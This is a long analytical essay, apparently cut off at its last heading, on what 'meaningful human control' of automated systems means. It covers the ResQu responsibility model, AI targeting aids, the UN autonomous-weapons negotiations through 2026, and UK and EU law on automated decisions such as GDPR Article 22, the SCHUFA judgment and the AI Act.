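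### How much of the outcome is due to the person?

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer propose a way to measure this in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. If an observer who knows only what the machine said can predict every strike, the human share of the outcome is 0. If the machine's output gives no clue about which strikes go ahead, the share is 1. In its simplest form, the measure is

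human share = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

where *Y* is the machine's classification, *Z* is whether the strike happens, and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain event has an entropy of 0. The top of the fraction is the uncertainty about the strike that remains once the observer knows what the machine said.

Suppose the system examined 2,000 objects to produce the list of 1,000 targets, and that nobody strikes an object it did not flag. The reviewer who catches five errors approves 995 strikes, so the probability of a strike across all 2,000 objects is almost exactly one half, and *H*(*Z*) is about 1 bit. If the system did not flag an object, no uncertainty remains. If it did, the chance of a rejection is 5 in 1,000, which leaves 0.045 bits. The average of the two is 0.023 bits, so the human share is about 2 per cent.

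| Reviewer | Targets rejected | Wrong targets struck | Valid targets spared | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Catches 5 of the 100 errors | 5 | 95 | 0 | 2% |
| Rejects 100 targets at random | 100 | 90 on average | 90 on average | 24% |
| Catches all 100 errors | 100 | 0 | 0 | 24% |

In the last two rows, a reviewer who rejects targets at random has the same share as one who makes no mistakes, because the share measures how much a person changes the outcome, not whether the change improves it. A very low share suggests that the reviewer may be approving whatever the system proposes, but a high share doesn't prove that the reviewer is exercising judgement.

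Measuring a person's contribution as a share can also undervalue rare interventions. Someone who approves 9,999 strikes and stops one on a hospital has a share of well under 1 per cent, even though stopping that strike matters greatly to the patients.

Douer and Meyer apply the model to an autonomous weapon, assuming that the operator is rational, knows how good the machine is and has some independent information. Even then, the human share falls below 20 per cent once the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, and it is close to zero when the machine is three times as good. They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", because a person may be formally in charge but contribute almost nothing.

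The human share rises again if the operator and the machine's designers weigh mistakes very differently. In one example, the machine is three times as good as the person. The human share is below 10 per cent when their thresholds for attacking are similar, but between 40 and 50 per cent when the thresholds differ more than tenfold. An officer who cares much more about civilian deaths than the designers did may therefore change many outcomes, even if the machine's sensors are better than the officer's eyesight.

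The model also gives the same score whether the weapon waits for the operator's approval or attacks unless the operator objects. That is right only if the operator always has time to respond. The model does not include time, so it cannot show what happens to the lorry when the eight seconds run out.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments that tested the model's predictions. Participants classified items with the help of better or worse automated aids. The predictions correlated strongly with how much participants actually contributed and with how much they felt they had contributed. The exception was participants who were poor at the task but had a very good aid, who relied on it too little and so took on more responsibility than was best for the result. An army that simply tried to increase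 the human share of responsibility could encourage this under-reliance.

### Target lists in Gaza and Iran

Armed forces already use AI to suggest targets for people to approve. These systems are not autonomous weapons, but a person reviewing their suggestions is in much the same position as the reviewer with the list of 1,000.

Israel used two systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. Early press accounts said that the people who checked Lavender's suggestions had only seconds for each. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post report of December 2024, think these accounts were "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders required in a target under their rules of engagement. This is an assessment by outside researchers, not an official denial, and it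 gives no other figure for how long the checks took. The claim about seconds is therefore weak evidence for any general conclusion about human review.

If Kahn and colleagues are right, an important human decision came earlier, when commanders chose the required level of confidence. If a commander accepts targets to which a system assigns exactly 90 per cent confidence, and the system's estimates are accurate, about 100 in every 1,000 will be wrong before anyone reviews them. Careful reviewers could reduce that number only if they had information the system had not already used.

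In the 2026 war against Iran, American forces used the Maven Smart System, which combines data and helps identify targets. According to press reports that Kahn and colleagues cite, it got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. Before the 2026 war, 20 people in an American army corps had used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 Iraq war.

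These figures measure how fast information reached a decision-maker, not how long anyone spent considering it. Commanders could use the time saved to examine each target more closely or to approve more targets.

### What helps

Some evidence supports cognitive forcing, which Holland Michel recommends for weapon interfaces. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such designs reduced over-trust in AI, though the task was planning healthy meals. For graver decisions, Holbrook and colleagues suggest having the person deliberate for a period before the AI gives its recommendation, or showing the AI's advice only if the person asks for it.

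Asking people to give their own answer before they hear the machine's is unlikely to be enough. Holbrook and colleagues' participants did this, and most still changed their answers when the robot disagreed. Holland Michel's version, in which the operator has to check other sources, is more promising because it would provide new information as well as a pause, but it would still need testing with soldiers.

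Explanations are a more popular remedy, but they can backfire. *Measuring the Human Contribution* cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, right or wrong. The human-AI team was no more accurate with explanations than when the AI showed only its answer and its confidence. This is a problem for proposals such as Amoroso and Tamburrini's, which rely partly on the system explaining why it suggests a target.

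The way a screen presents information can matter more. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) compared an augmented-reality "X-ray" view with a small flat map. Participants wrongly relied on the AI an average of 1.41 times with the X-ray view and 0.72 times with the map. They wrongly failed to rely on it 1.63 times with the X-ray view and 0.84 times with the map. The map roughly halved both kinds of mistake, and decisions with AI help took less than a second longer. The same map might not suit a weapon, but armies could compare displays in this way before buying them.

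The best evidence for training is the West Point study, with the doubts already mentioned. The cadets also paid more attention to whether an adviser had been thoroughly tested. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that it had undergone extensive testing as when told that testing was still going on, while the matched members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. Hawley recommended training Patriot crews in judgement instead of drills, and the Defense Science Board, in a passage he quotes, wanted exercises with "unbriefed surprises". Both recommendations make sense, since a crew that has never seen its system make a mistake has had no practice in catching one. But Bode and Watts warn that training is "not a panacea", and it could not have restored the missing marks in Holbrook and colleagues' experiment.

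More time probably helps when people can use it to find something out. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds differed in both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the effect of time alone is unclear.

One person who spends 20 seconds on each target can review 1,000 targets in under six hours. At ten minutes each, the same list takes 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. An army that wants ten-minute reviews therefore has to employ many more reviewers or attack fewer targets, and either way it would lose some of the speed it bought the system for.

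## How governments have worded the requirement, and whether it is a legal duty

No treaty specifies how long an army's reviewers must spend on each target. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply whatever weapon the army uses, but governments disagree about whether those rules also oblige it to keep people in control. This dispute has shaped successive drafts, and their wording has moved a long way from "meaningful".

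### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

Several states welcomed "meaningful human control" in 2014 as a basis for discussion, but by 2018 it was one of 192 phrases that delegates could form by combining terms from the chair's list. According to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*, the Group of Governmental Experts also considered wording without an adjective like "meaningful", in which a human operator or commander "exercises judgement over the operational context".

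The rolling text introduced a new qualifier, "context-appropriate". Digital Watch reports that the November 2024 version would have prohibited LAWS without context-appropriate human control and judgement. By May 2025 the phrase was "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which delegations discussed at the online consultation on 28 May. Varella lists Australia, Brazil, Germany, Ireland, the UK and the ICRC among its supporters. Austria and Belgium also accepted it but would have preferred stronger language that included "meaningful". Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it.

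Supporters liked the phrase because it lets the requirement vary with context. Brazil called it an elegant way to show that the control required depends on the weapon, its surroundings and its mission. The UK argued that people must consider the context to make informed judgements about a weapon and control its effects. Australia accepted the phrase as a compromise. The phrase is also closer than "meaningful" to the American formula, "appropriate levels of human judgment", but this did not persuade the United States.

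The new adjective suggests a minimum less strongly. An army with poor surveillance of a town and an unreliable radio link could argue that very little control is appropriate there because very little is possible. Human Rights Watch objected to this reasoning, telling the meeting that the level of human judgement and control should determine whether a context is appropriate, "not the other way around". On that view, the army should keep the weapon out of the town. Ireland supported the new phrase but also wanted a minimum, asking states to prohibit any weapon over which people cannot exercise context-appropriate judgement and control.

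### Why judgement and control appear together

The new phrase mentions both judgement and control, where the old one mentioned only control, and the two terms correspond roughly to the two readings of "meaningful". In May 2025 the UK described judgement as the ability to decide, or form an objective opinion about, which action to take, such as where, when and how to use a LAWS. It described control as the means of ensuring human intervention across the weapon's life cycle and of controlling its effects in use.

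Mexico placed judgement before control. In its view, someone first weighs the expected use of force against the law and ethical considerations. Part of this happens in the abstract, when reviewers ask whether a weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. People then need control over the weapon's operation, and especially over its effects. South Africa wanted the text to set out judgement and control separately, so that somebody would be accountable for authorising the weapon's use and somebody for engaging a target. Australia, by contrast, counted even design and testing as control.

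Germany separated judgement from control less sharply. It said that human control includes an element of judgement as well as technical control, because the humans who control algorithms and operations apply judgement within the chain of command. If that is right, adding the word "judgement" only makes explicit what "control" already includes. Article 36's example of a person pressing a button suggests that making it explicit is still worthwhile.

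The United States objected to combining the terms "in a single package", because it thought a single standard would leave more room for different interpretations. In the December 2025 text, for example, judgement and control "is needed", in the singular, so a state might claim that a lot of one makes up for too little of the other. A general might think for days before releasing a weapon whose effects nobody can limit, or an army might build a perfect abort link and give it to a bored operator. Neither case would meet a requirement for both judgement and control. The United States proposed setting out the existing legal rules and specific measures instead, but these would not necessarily connect the person's judgement to the weapon either.

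### What the December 2025 text asked for

The GGE on LAWS rolling text of 18 December 2025 covers the human role mainly in paragraphs 6 and 7 of Box III. Under paragraph 6, context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed to ensure that the use and effects of LAWS comply with international law, in particular IHL. Paragraph 7 gives a non-exhaustive list of five measures through which states "should" ensure such judgement and control.

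| Measure | What states should ensure | What it mainly governs |
|---|---|---|
| A | The weapon operates under a responsible chain of command and control, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and people give due regard to ethics | People |
| B | Those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, partly by limiting types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | Limits on use |
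| C | The system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning in real time | The system |
| D | People can deactivate the system in time, and/or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself | The system |
| E | The weapon stays within a defined perimeter, and its users restrict it to military objects | Limits on use |

Four of the five measures concern the weapon or the limits on its use, so paragraph 7 fits the control reading better. Measure B also places a demand on people, who must do the anticipating. Only measure A is mainly about the person, and it doesn't specify when or how carefully the human must assess the law.

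The text also calls for realistic testing, training and guidance, and measures to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible" (Box IV), and for interfaces that people can understand (Box V). These measures would help an operator think well, but none requires that the operator have enough time to think or limits the number of decisions per hour. In version B of the lorry strike, a trained operator with a clear screen could still approve every target on sight, even if the state had taken every listed measure.

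Version A shows a gap in measure D. Because of the "and/or", a munition that destroys itself after an hour could satisfy the measure without any abort link. The munition would eventually stop being dangerous, but nobody could save the lorry. Self-destruction is useful against weapons that get lost, but somebody who now knows a strike is wrong needs a way to deactivate the weapon.

Measure E is also looser than its supporters would like. The ICRC cites it as an earlier version of the restriction to military objectives by nature. But the text refers to "military objects", which is not the usual legal term, and a state might apply it to a bus that happens to be carrying soldiers.

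The verbs in Box III differ in strength. It opens with prohibitions, including one on using LAWS whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, "as required by IHL". Human judgement and control is only "needed", and states "should" take the measures. This wording was also provisional, because the group worked on the understanding that nothing had reached consensus until everything had.

### Is it already law?

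Russia said in May 2025 that the phrase "meaningful human control" had no general relation to international law and was too subjective. The United States called it a new term that international humanitarian law (IHL) does not require. It accepted that controlling a weapon is one way to comply with IHL, but denied that it is the only way.

Australia said that neither treaties nor customary law require human control as such, and that control is a means of complying with existing rules. The UK agreed that there is no separate rule requiring human control, but called it essential for compliance.

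The word "essential" matters because states have to comply with IHL. If they can do so only by keeping humans in control, then they have to keep humans in control, even though no treaty explicitly requires it. The United States avoids this conclusion by treating control as one measure among several.

On 1 September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC said that its demand for control over a weapon's effects came from existing international humanitarian law and was not a new rule. Users must already be able to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of their weapons, and the prohibition in the December text refers to the same kind of duty. The control reading, at least in the ICRC's version, therefore has a fairly good basis in existing law.

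The legal basis is weaker for reading "meaningful" as a description of the human. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, and an officer who approves targets without looking at them would have trouble showing such care. But no rule says how long the officer must deliberate or how much attention they must pay.

The difference between a duty and a means would matter most for a very reliable weapon. Suppose a weapon met the requirements of distinction, proportionality and precautions in every attack with nobody controlling it. A state would break the law each time it used this weapon if control is a duty in its own right, but not if control is only a means of meeting those requirements. Nobody has such a weapon, but governments that expect to build one have a reason to prefer the view that control is only a means.

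Austria argued that the phrase "meaningful human control" was not far from existing concepts, citing a customary rule and an article of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions on precautions in attack. It also argued that new technology justifies new concepts and that developing the law is part of states' job, and gave the Convention on Cluster Munitions as one precedent. The two arguments are compatible, because a duty to call off an unlawful attack already presupposes someone who can call it off, and a treaty could make that a general requirement. The United States replied that no treaty or customary rule had developed in this way.

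Mexico preferred to seek agreement on specific new rules rather than impose a common understanding of the old ones. South Korea also wanted new rules, but only clearly defined ones. It suggested a footnote or a single page to explain the phrase if it stayed. Austria offered an annex with examples of good practice.

Article 36, which had coined "meaningful human control", now treated both that phrase and its replacement as an "overarching shorthand" for the human element. It said both phrases get their substance from more specific duties to control the context in which the weapon operates and to understand the weapon. This is surprisingly close to the American position, since both would rely on detailed provisions to give the requirement its content. But the United States thought the shorthand confusing, and Article 36 wanted the CCW to make new law. If Article 36 is right about the shorthand,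 losing a particular phrase matters less than losing the specific duties that give it substance.

Whether any law requires human control can also affect private contracts. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) quotes the alleged wording of OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of War, which bars the use of OpenAI's system to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The United States holds that IHL contains no such requirement, and the best-known formula in Directive 3000.09 refers to human judgment rather than control. Unless some other law or policy requires human control, the clause may therefore prohibit much less than it seems to.

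### How the phrase changed in 2026

The main wording changed roughly as follows:

| Date | Wording |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Meaningful human control |
| May to December 2025 | Context-appropriate human judgement and control |
| July 2026 | Human judgement and control |
| September 2026 | Control and human judgement |

The December 2025 text kept the phrase but moved it from Box II to Box III. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the chair explained the move by saying that Box II covers existing obligations under IHL, while Box III covers obligations specific to LAWS. The move therefore made the phrase look less like a restatement of existing law. Some observers at the consultation on 28 January wanted stronger wording that would require people to always keep judgement and control over a weapon's critical functions.

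At the formal session of 2–6 March, the United States rejected "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Many delegations considered this insufficient to protect civilians or uphold the law. Pakistan argued that states should ask whether the safeguards could meet the challenges of this century, not whether the words already appeared in IHL. Meanwhile, support for negotiations was growing. In September 2025, 42 states had said in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text (Varella 2025, *Make It or Break It*). By the end of the March session, the number had risen to more than 70.

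The chair circulated a new version, without the boxes, on 5 June and put it into a draft final report on 7 July, according to the United Nations transcript of his remarks at the opening of the last session on 31 August. The adjective "context-appropriate" seems to have been removed by July. The ICRC described paragraph 36 of the July draft as a requirement for "human judgement and control". Norway defended that wording in September but already regarded it as a major concession.

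Although the adjective was gone, the further suggestions that the chair circulated on 11 August still had a paragraph on context, between one that introduced the human role and one that listed the measures. Canada wanted to keep the paragraph on context because people need to consider the context when they decide which control measures an attack requires. The chair also changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement", which led to one of the main arguments of the final session.

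Israel supported the reordering, saying that the old order presented the pair as one concept and could lead people to think that humans must continuously control a weapon while it operates. The UK thought that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that may be necessary for compliance. A software limit, for instance, can be a control even though no human applies it at the time. The UK considered it critical to keep human judgement in applying the law.

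Pakistan answered that human beings always take control measures, such as setting the area, limiting the duration and keeping the ability to switch the weapon off, just as they always make judgements. If "human" applied only to "judgement", readers might conclude that a machine could control itself. Human Rights Watch, in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), also strongly recommended linking "human" to both "judgement" and "control".

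Pakistan seems right about the risk, though the UK's point about controls is fair. A thermostat controls a room's temperature with nobody present, so "control" without "human" can describe a system that works without people. The chair's next sentence partly addressed this by specifying that human beings exercise the control, directly or indirectly. Greece and Colombia mentioned this clarification when explaining why they could accept the new order.

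### From a judgement to its effects

That sentence continued with the condition that people determine, from the anticipated effects of the attack, that the use will comply with the law. Norway read this as suggesting that a determination before activation is always enough, and objected that the duty of constant care requires people to reassess as circumstances change. Pakistan worried that a state could satisfy the paragraph by making the determination in good faith, even if it had no way to constrain what the weapon did next.

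According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September, Ireland proposed that humans must also keep the ability to act on their judgement for as long as the system operates. Norway proposed similar wording that mentioned reassessment. These proposals come closest to writing the joint reading into the text, because they require both a person's judgement and a connection between that judgement and the weapon. In version A of the lorry strike, the operator judged correctly but could not act on that judgement, so the strike would fail this test.

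Singapore thought that the Irish wording implied constant control, which it considered incompatible with autonomy and impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway replied that the wording didn't require constant control, only that people be able to apply their judgement to the weapon when the law demands one. This answers the objection about autonomy, but the one about air defence remains if circumstances change during the last few seconds. The ship's crew facing five missiles may then have to rely on limits that people set earlier.

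Israel, by contrast, wanted wording that would allow direct or indirect control "provided that the use of laws will comply with applicable IHL" (the automatic transcript spells LAWS as "laws"). This wording would focus on the legal outcome and leave out how people reach their decisions. States must comply with IHL anyway, so the condition would add very little to their existing obligations.

Pakistan also explained how it differed from the United States. Both were willing to say that people should give effect to their judgements, but the United States seemed to think that acting with care might be enough. Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. A commander can take great care without affecting what the weapon does. The American proposal of March, "good faith human judgement and care", has this weakness unless something else in the text makes up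 for it.

Delegates then disagreed about how binding the measures should be. Israel wanted to introduce them as things that control and human judgement "can include, where appropriate". Canada did not consider them existing or cumulative obligations. The ICRC insisted that all of them were necessary for autonomous weapons, though the details could vary. Norway praised the chair's introductory words because they made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Pakistan preferred mandatory measures but would accept leaving the matter open rather than making them optional. This is an example of what Crootof calls constructive ambiguity. It was probably necessary for agreement, but a commander who reads the list still won't know whether a measure is compulsory.

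### What survived in the final report

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Presenting it a few days later, the chair said it contained a requirement of control and human judgement, and covered how people exercise them and relevant measures, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Turkey also referred to "control and human judgment" in the UN transcript of 4 September. These accounts suggest that the report puts "control" before "human judgement" and omits "context-appropriate".

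The group may also have removed the separate paragraph on context, which was still in the draft of 3 September. When Turkey spoke the next day, the paragraphs on measures and legal reviews were each numbered one lower than before, so the group had probably deleted an earlier paragraph or merged it with another. Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

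Dropping the qualifier brings back a problem that Article 36 raised in 2013, when it argued that "human control" without an adjective excludes almost nothing. Some delegates tried to restore the limit that the adjective had set. Nigeria did not want indirect control to permit "nominal or ineffective human involvement", and Bangladesh said that human judgement must remain meaningful in relation to the circumstances in which people use force. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event on 1 September whose title included "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

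In January, observers complained that the December text omitted previously agreed language on the predictability, traceability and reliability of LAWS. By July, as the ICRC noted, paragraph 39(c) of the draft report included the requirement that LAWS be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

The terms caused trouble because they come from engineering and have no settled legal meaning. According to the United Nations transcript of 2 September, the UK said that "traceable" usually refers to reconstructing the data and decision logic behind an AI system's output, not to finding the person responsible for it. The UK preferred to refer simply to explainability. This use of "traceable" also differs from the Delft tracing condition, which requires a person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. An army could reconstruct every step the software took to produce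 an output without having such a person.

Australia and Singapore wanted "adequately" or "sufficiently" before some of the four terms, since no system is perfectly predictable. Australia said the system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. Mexico and Peru supported the four terms, and Ukraine considered predictability and reliability common sense for any responsible user of such weapons.

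According to the United Nations transcript, the chair presented a revised draft on 3 September that kept the disputed terms but explained what they meant in this setting. He also softened another part of the paragraph so that states would have to ensure only that people *can* understand a system, not that they do, because understanding is difficult to ensure. In his later account of the final report, he mentioned a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of LAWS in different circumstances, but none of the four terms. The terms may have survived in the detailed provisions, but the clearest surviving commitment is the one about understanding.

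The change from "understand" to "can understand" matters if "meaningful" describes the human. An operator who has a clear manual but never opens it can understand the weapon without actually understanding it. The commander in the desert example, who wrongly thought a weapon would work just as well in a town, could have had such a manual.

### Agreement without a new duty

France and Portugal urged flexibility in September because the group was not writing a treaty, which helps to explain how states with such different legal views could adopt the same report. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the report created no new legal obligations. Turkey added that the references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing IHL, and that "must" applied to each state only as far as that state's own obligations did. The report recommended that the Review Conference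 endorse its elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

The consensus is still useful because other states can now ask the United States and Russia to explain how a particular weapon satisfies the text. Both countries accepted wording that includes control and human judgement, after opposing the earlier phrase in 2025. But a state that agreed to the wording on condition that it changes nothing has not accepted a new duty, and the report is weak evidence that customary law already contains one.

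Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol at the Review Conference in November. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* suggests that a large majority of the convention's 128 parties may have agreed with them, although Jurist describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing IHL covers these weapons. The convention decides by consensus, so a majority could not overrule them.

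The GGE will therefore draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and only then recommend whether it should be binding. The conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, defended this compromise as a significant step forward. Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to deliberate would not settle the outstanding issues. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

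Putting off the decision on whether the text will be binding will make drafting harder. In September the chair had to delete a paragraph about manufacturing and acquiring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. The same problem will arise in 2027 with every measure on human control, because the drafters will have to choose between the two verbs before governments decide.

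## "Meaningful human involvement" in civilian law on automated decisions

The British Parliament put "meaningful" into law while diplomats were dropping it from their drafts. Since 5 February 2026, under UK data protection law, a decision about someone counts as made by a machine alone if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and this determines what that person can demand. The phrase developed from an EU rule, though the rule itself does not contain it.

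### A way around "solely"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may take such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

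The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole. A bank could pay a clerk to click "confirm" under every refusal and then claim that a human had taken part. The clerk's role would be like that of the button-presser Article 36 describes.

The Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU regulators, issued its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* in 2017 and revised them in February 2018. Under the guidelines, an organisation does not escape the GDPR's prohibition on solely automated decisions by having employees rubber-stamp the system's output (IAPP, *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*). Oversight is meaningful only if it comes from someone with the "authority and competence to change the decision". The reviewer should also thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the person concerned has added (Hunton Andrews Kurth, *Article 29 Working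 Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*).

The reviewer contributes competence and a thorough assessment, but the reviewer's authority depends partly on the bank's rules and software, because a reviewer whose screen has only a "confirm" button cannot change the decision.

Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) summarises that year's advice from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), on how an organisation might notice a token review. Reviewers need authority to override the system and confidence that nobody will penalise them for doing so. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. Evidence of assessment matters because careful reviewers of an accurate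 system will also agree with it most of the time.

### The SCHUFA judgment

A human step in a decision may be genuine and still change very little. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to lenders. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) case usually known as *SCHUFA*, a lender had refused a loan to an applicant, whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from the company. She asked SCHUFA for her data and wanted it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal the inputs and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

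The Court did not accept that this took SCHUFA outside Article 22. The article applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a score that plays a "determining role" in whether someone gets credit. It relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refuse credit to applicants with low scores. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the conclusion depends on this factual finding.

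The Court also saw a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. OQ could not have demanded the details from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not officially have decided anything, and the lender could not have supplied them because lenders generally don't have them. This resembles an attack in which the commander relied on the analysts and the analysts relied on the sensor.

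The Court did not examine how carefully the lender's staff had considered OQ's application. It did not need to, because it treated the score itself as the decision. Its approach depends on outcomes, while the ICO's 2019 advice depends on what reviewers do, so the two can give different answers. Suppose a bank's clerks spend half an hour on each of 1,000 applications with low scores and refuse 990. The refusals would not count as solely automated on the ICO's test, because the clerks can show that they assessed every file. But the agency's score could still be an automated decision in its own right. The Court named no percentage, but 99 per cent is probably "almost all cases".

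### The adjective in a statute

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. The new Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. The Act names only one factor that people must consider in judging this: how far the decision comes from profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. It also lets a minister make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, that declare whether particular kinds of case have meaningful human involvement.

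The Act also changed the consequences. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO describing a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A British bank may now let software refuse loans by itself, as long as the bank tells applicants about the decision, lets them make representations and contest the result, and gives them access to human intervention. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses especially sensitive data, such as health records.

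Parliament chose a different test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An opportunity is enough, even if nobody uses it. The operator in version B of the lorry strike, who approved every target on sight, had such an opportunity, so a similar decision by an intelligence officer would not be entirely automated. This test is therefore close to the control reading, while the other test in the same Act also depends on what the person contributed.

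The ICO filled in the second test in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance of 31 March on automated decision-making (ADM). For their involvement to be meaningful, a person should:

- assess and review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
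- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects people to apply these criteria to every decision before it takes effect, and the organisation to keep a record. Designing the system does not count, because that happens long before anyone takes a decision about a particular person. Spot checks are not enough either. Suppose a bank's software recommends 2,000 refusals a day. Checking 5 per cent of them for ten minutes each takes about 17 hours of staff time but leaves 1,900 applicants with no human involvement. Checking them all takes about 333 hours, which would occupy about 42 clerks working eight-hour days. Many banks would presumably rather admit that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards.

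One of the ICO's examples distinguishes a human decision from a machine's. A business decides which payment cards it accepts, and its system accepts or rejects cards accordingly. The ICO considers this the business's decision, since the system only applies a simple rule. By contrast, a system that predicts from someone's past behaviour whether they will be a reliable tenant makes its own judgement, even though people wrote the software.

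These criteria are still in draft. The ICO plans to use the final guidance to prepare a statutory code of practice, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). In its *ADM impact assessment* (2026), the ICO acknowledges evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### "Mere presence" is not enough

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights addressed the same problem in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. The committee called for an AI Bill and a new regulator, and argued that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. On human review, it said that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement or intervention. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes this sentence and explains that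 the committee wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output.

That standard is demanding, given how readily Holbrook and colleagues' participants changed correct answers when a robot disagreed. It mainly concerns the reviewer's thinking. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer must also have permission and practical power to act on their judgement in the time available. This addition makes the standard fit the joint reading.

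Crick also cites a 2022 review by Green of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Green argued that such policies often depend on people doing things that the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably, and that the policies may give false reassurance about flawed systems. A better definition of meaningful involvement would not resolve this objection, because an organisation may be unable to find people who can meet the definition.

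The committee's recommendations do not change the law. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government had made no commitments by its deadline for responding.

### A standard for the system

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring that can deny people a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Developers must build these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, according to INNOQ's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text. *Article 14* requires that these people be able to interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

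This is close to the control reading, since it is mainly about what the system lets people do. But the article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, which concerns their state of mind. Another article of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

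Article 22 of the GDPR does not divide duties between developers and users. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) gives the example of Uber, which had built its own system and still owed people meaningful human involvement.

Article 14 does not yet bind sellers of credit-scoring software. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply to uses such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The EU postponed the dates partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

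*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) predicts that compliance tests will range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. An inspector could use a checklist to confirm that a screen has an override button, but would need an experiment to find out whether clerks press it when a score is wrong.

### One loan and three clerks

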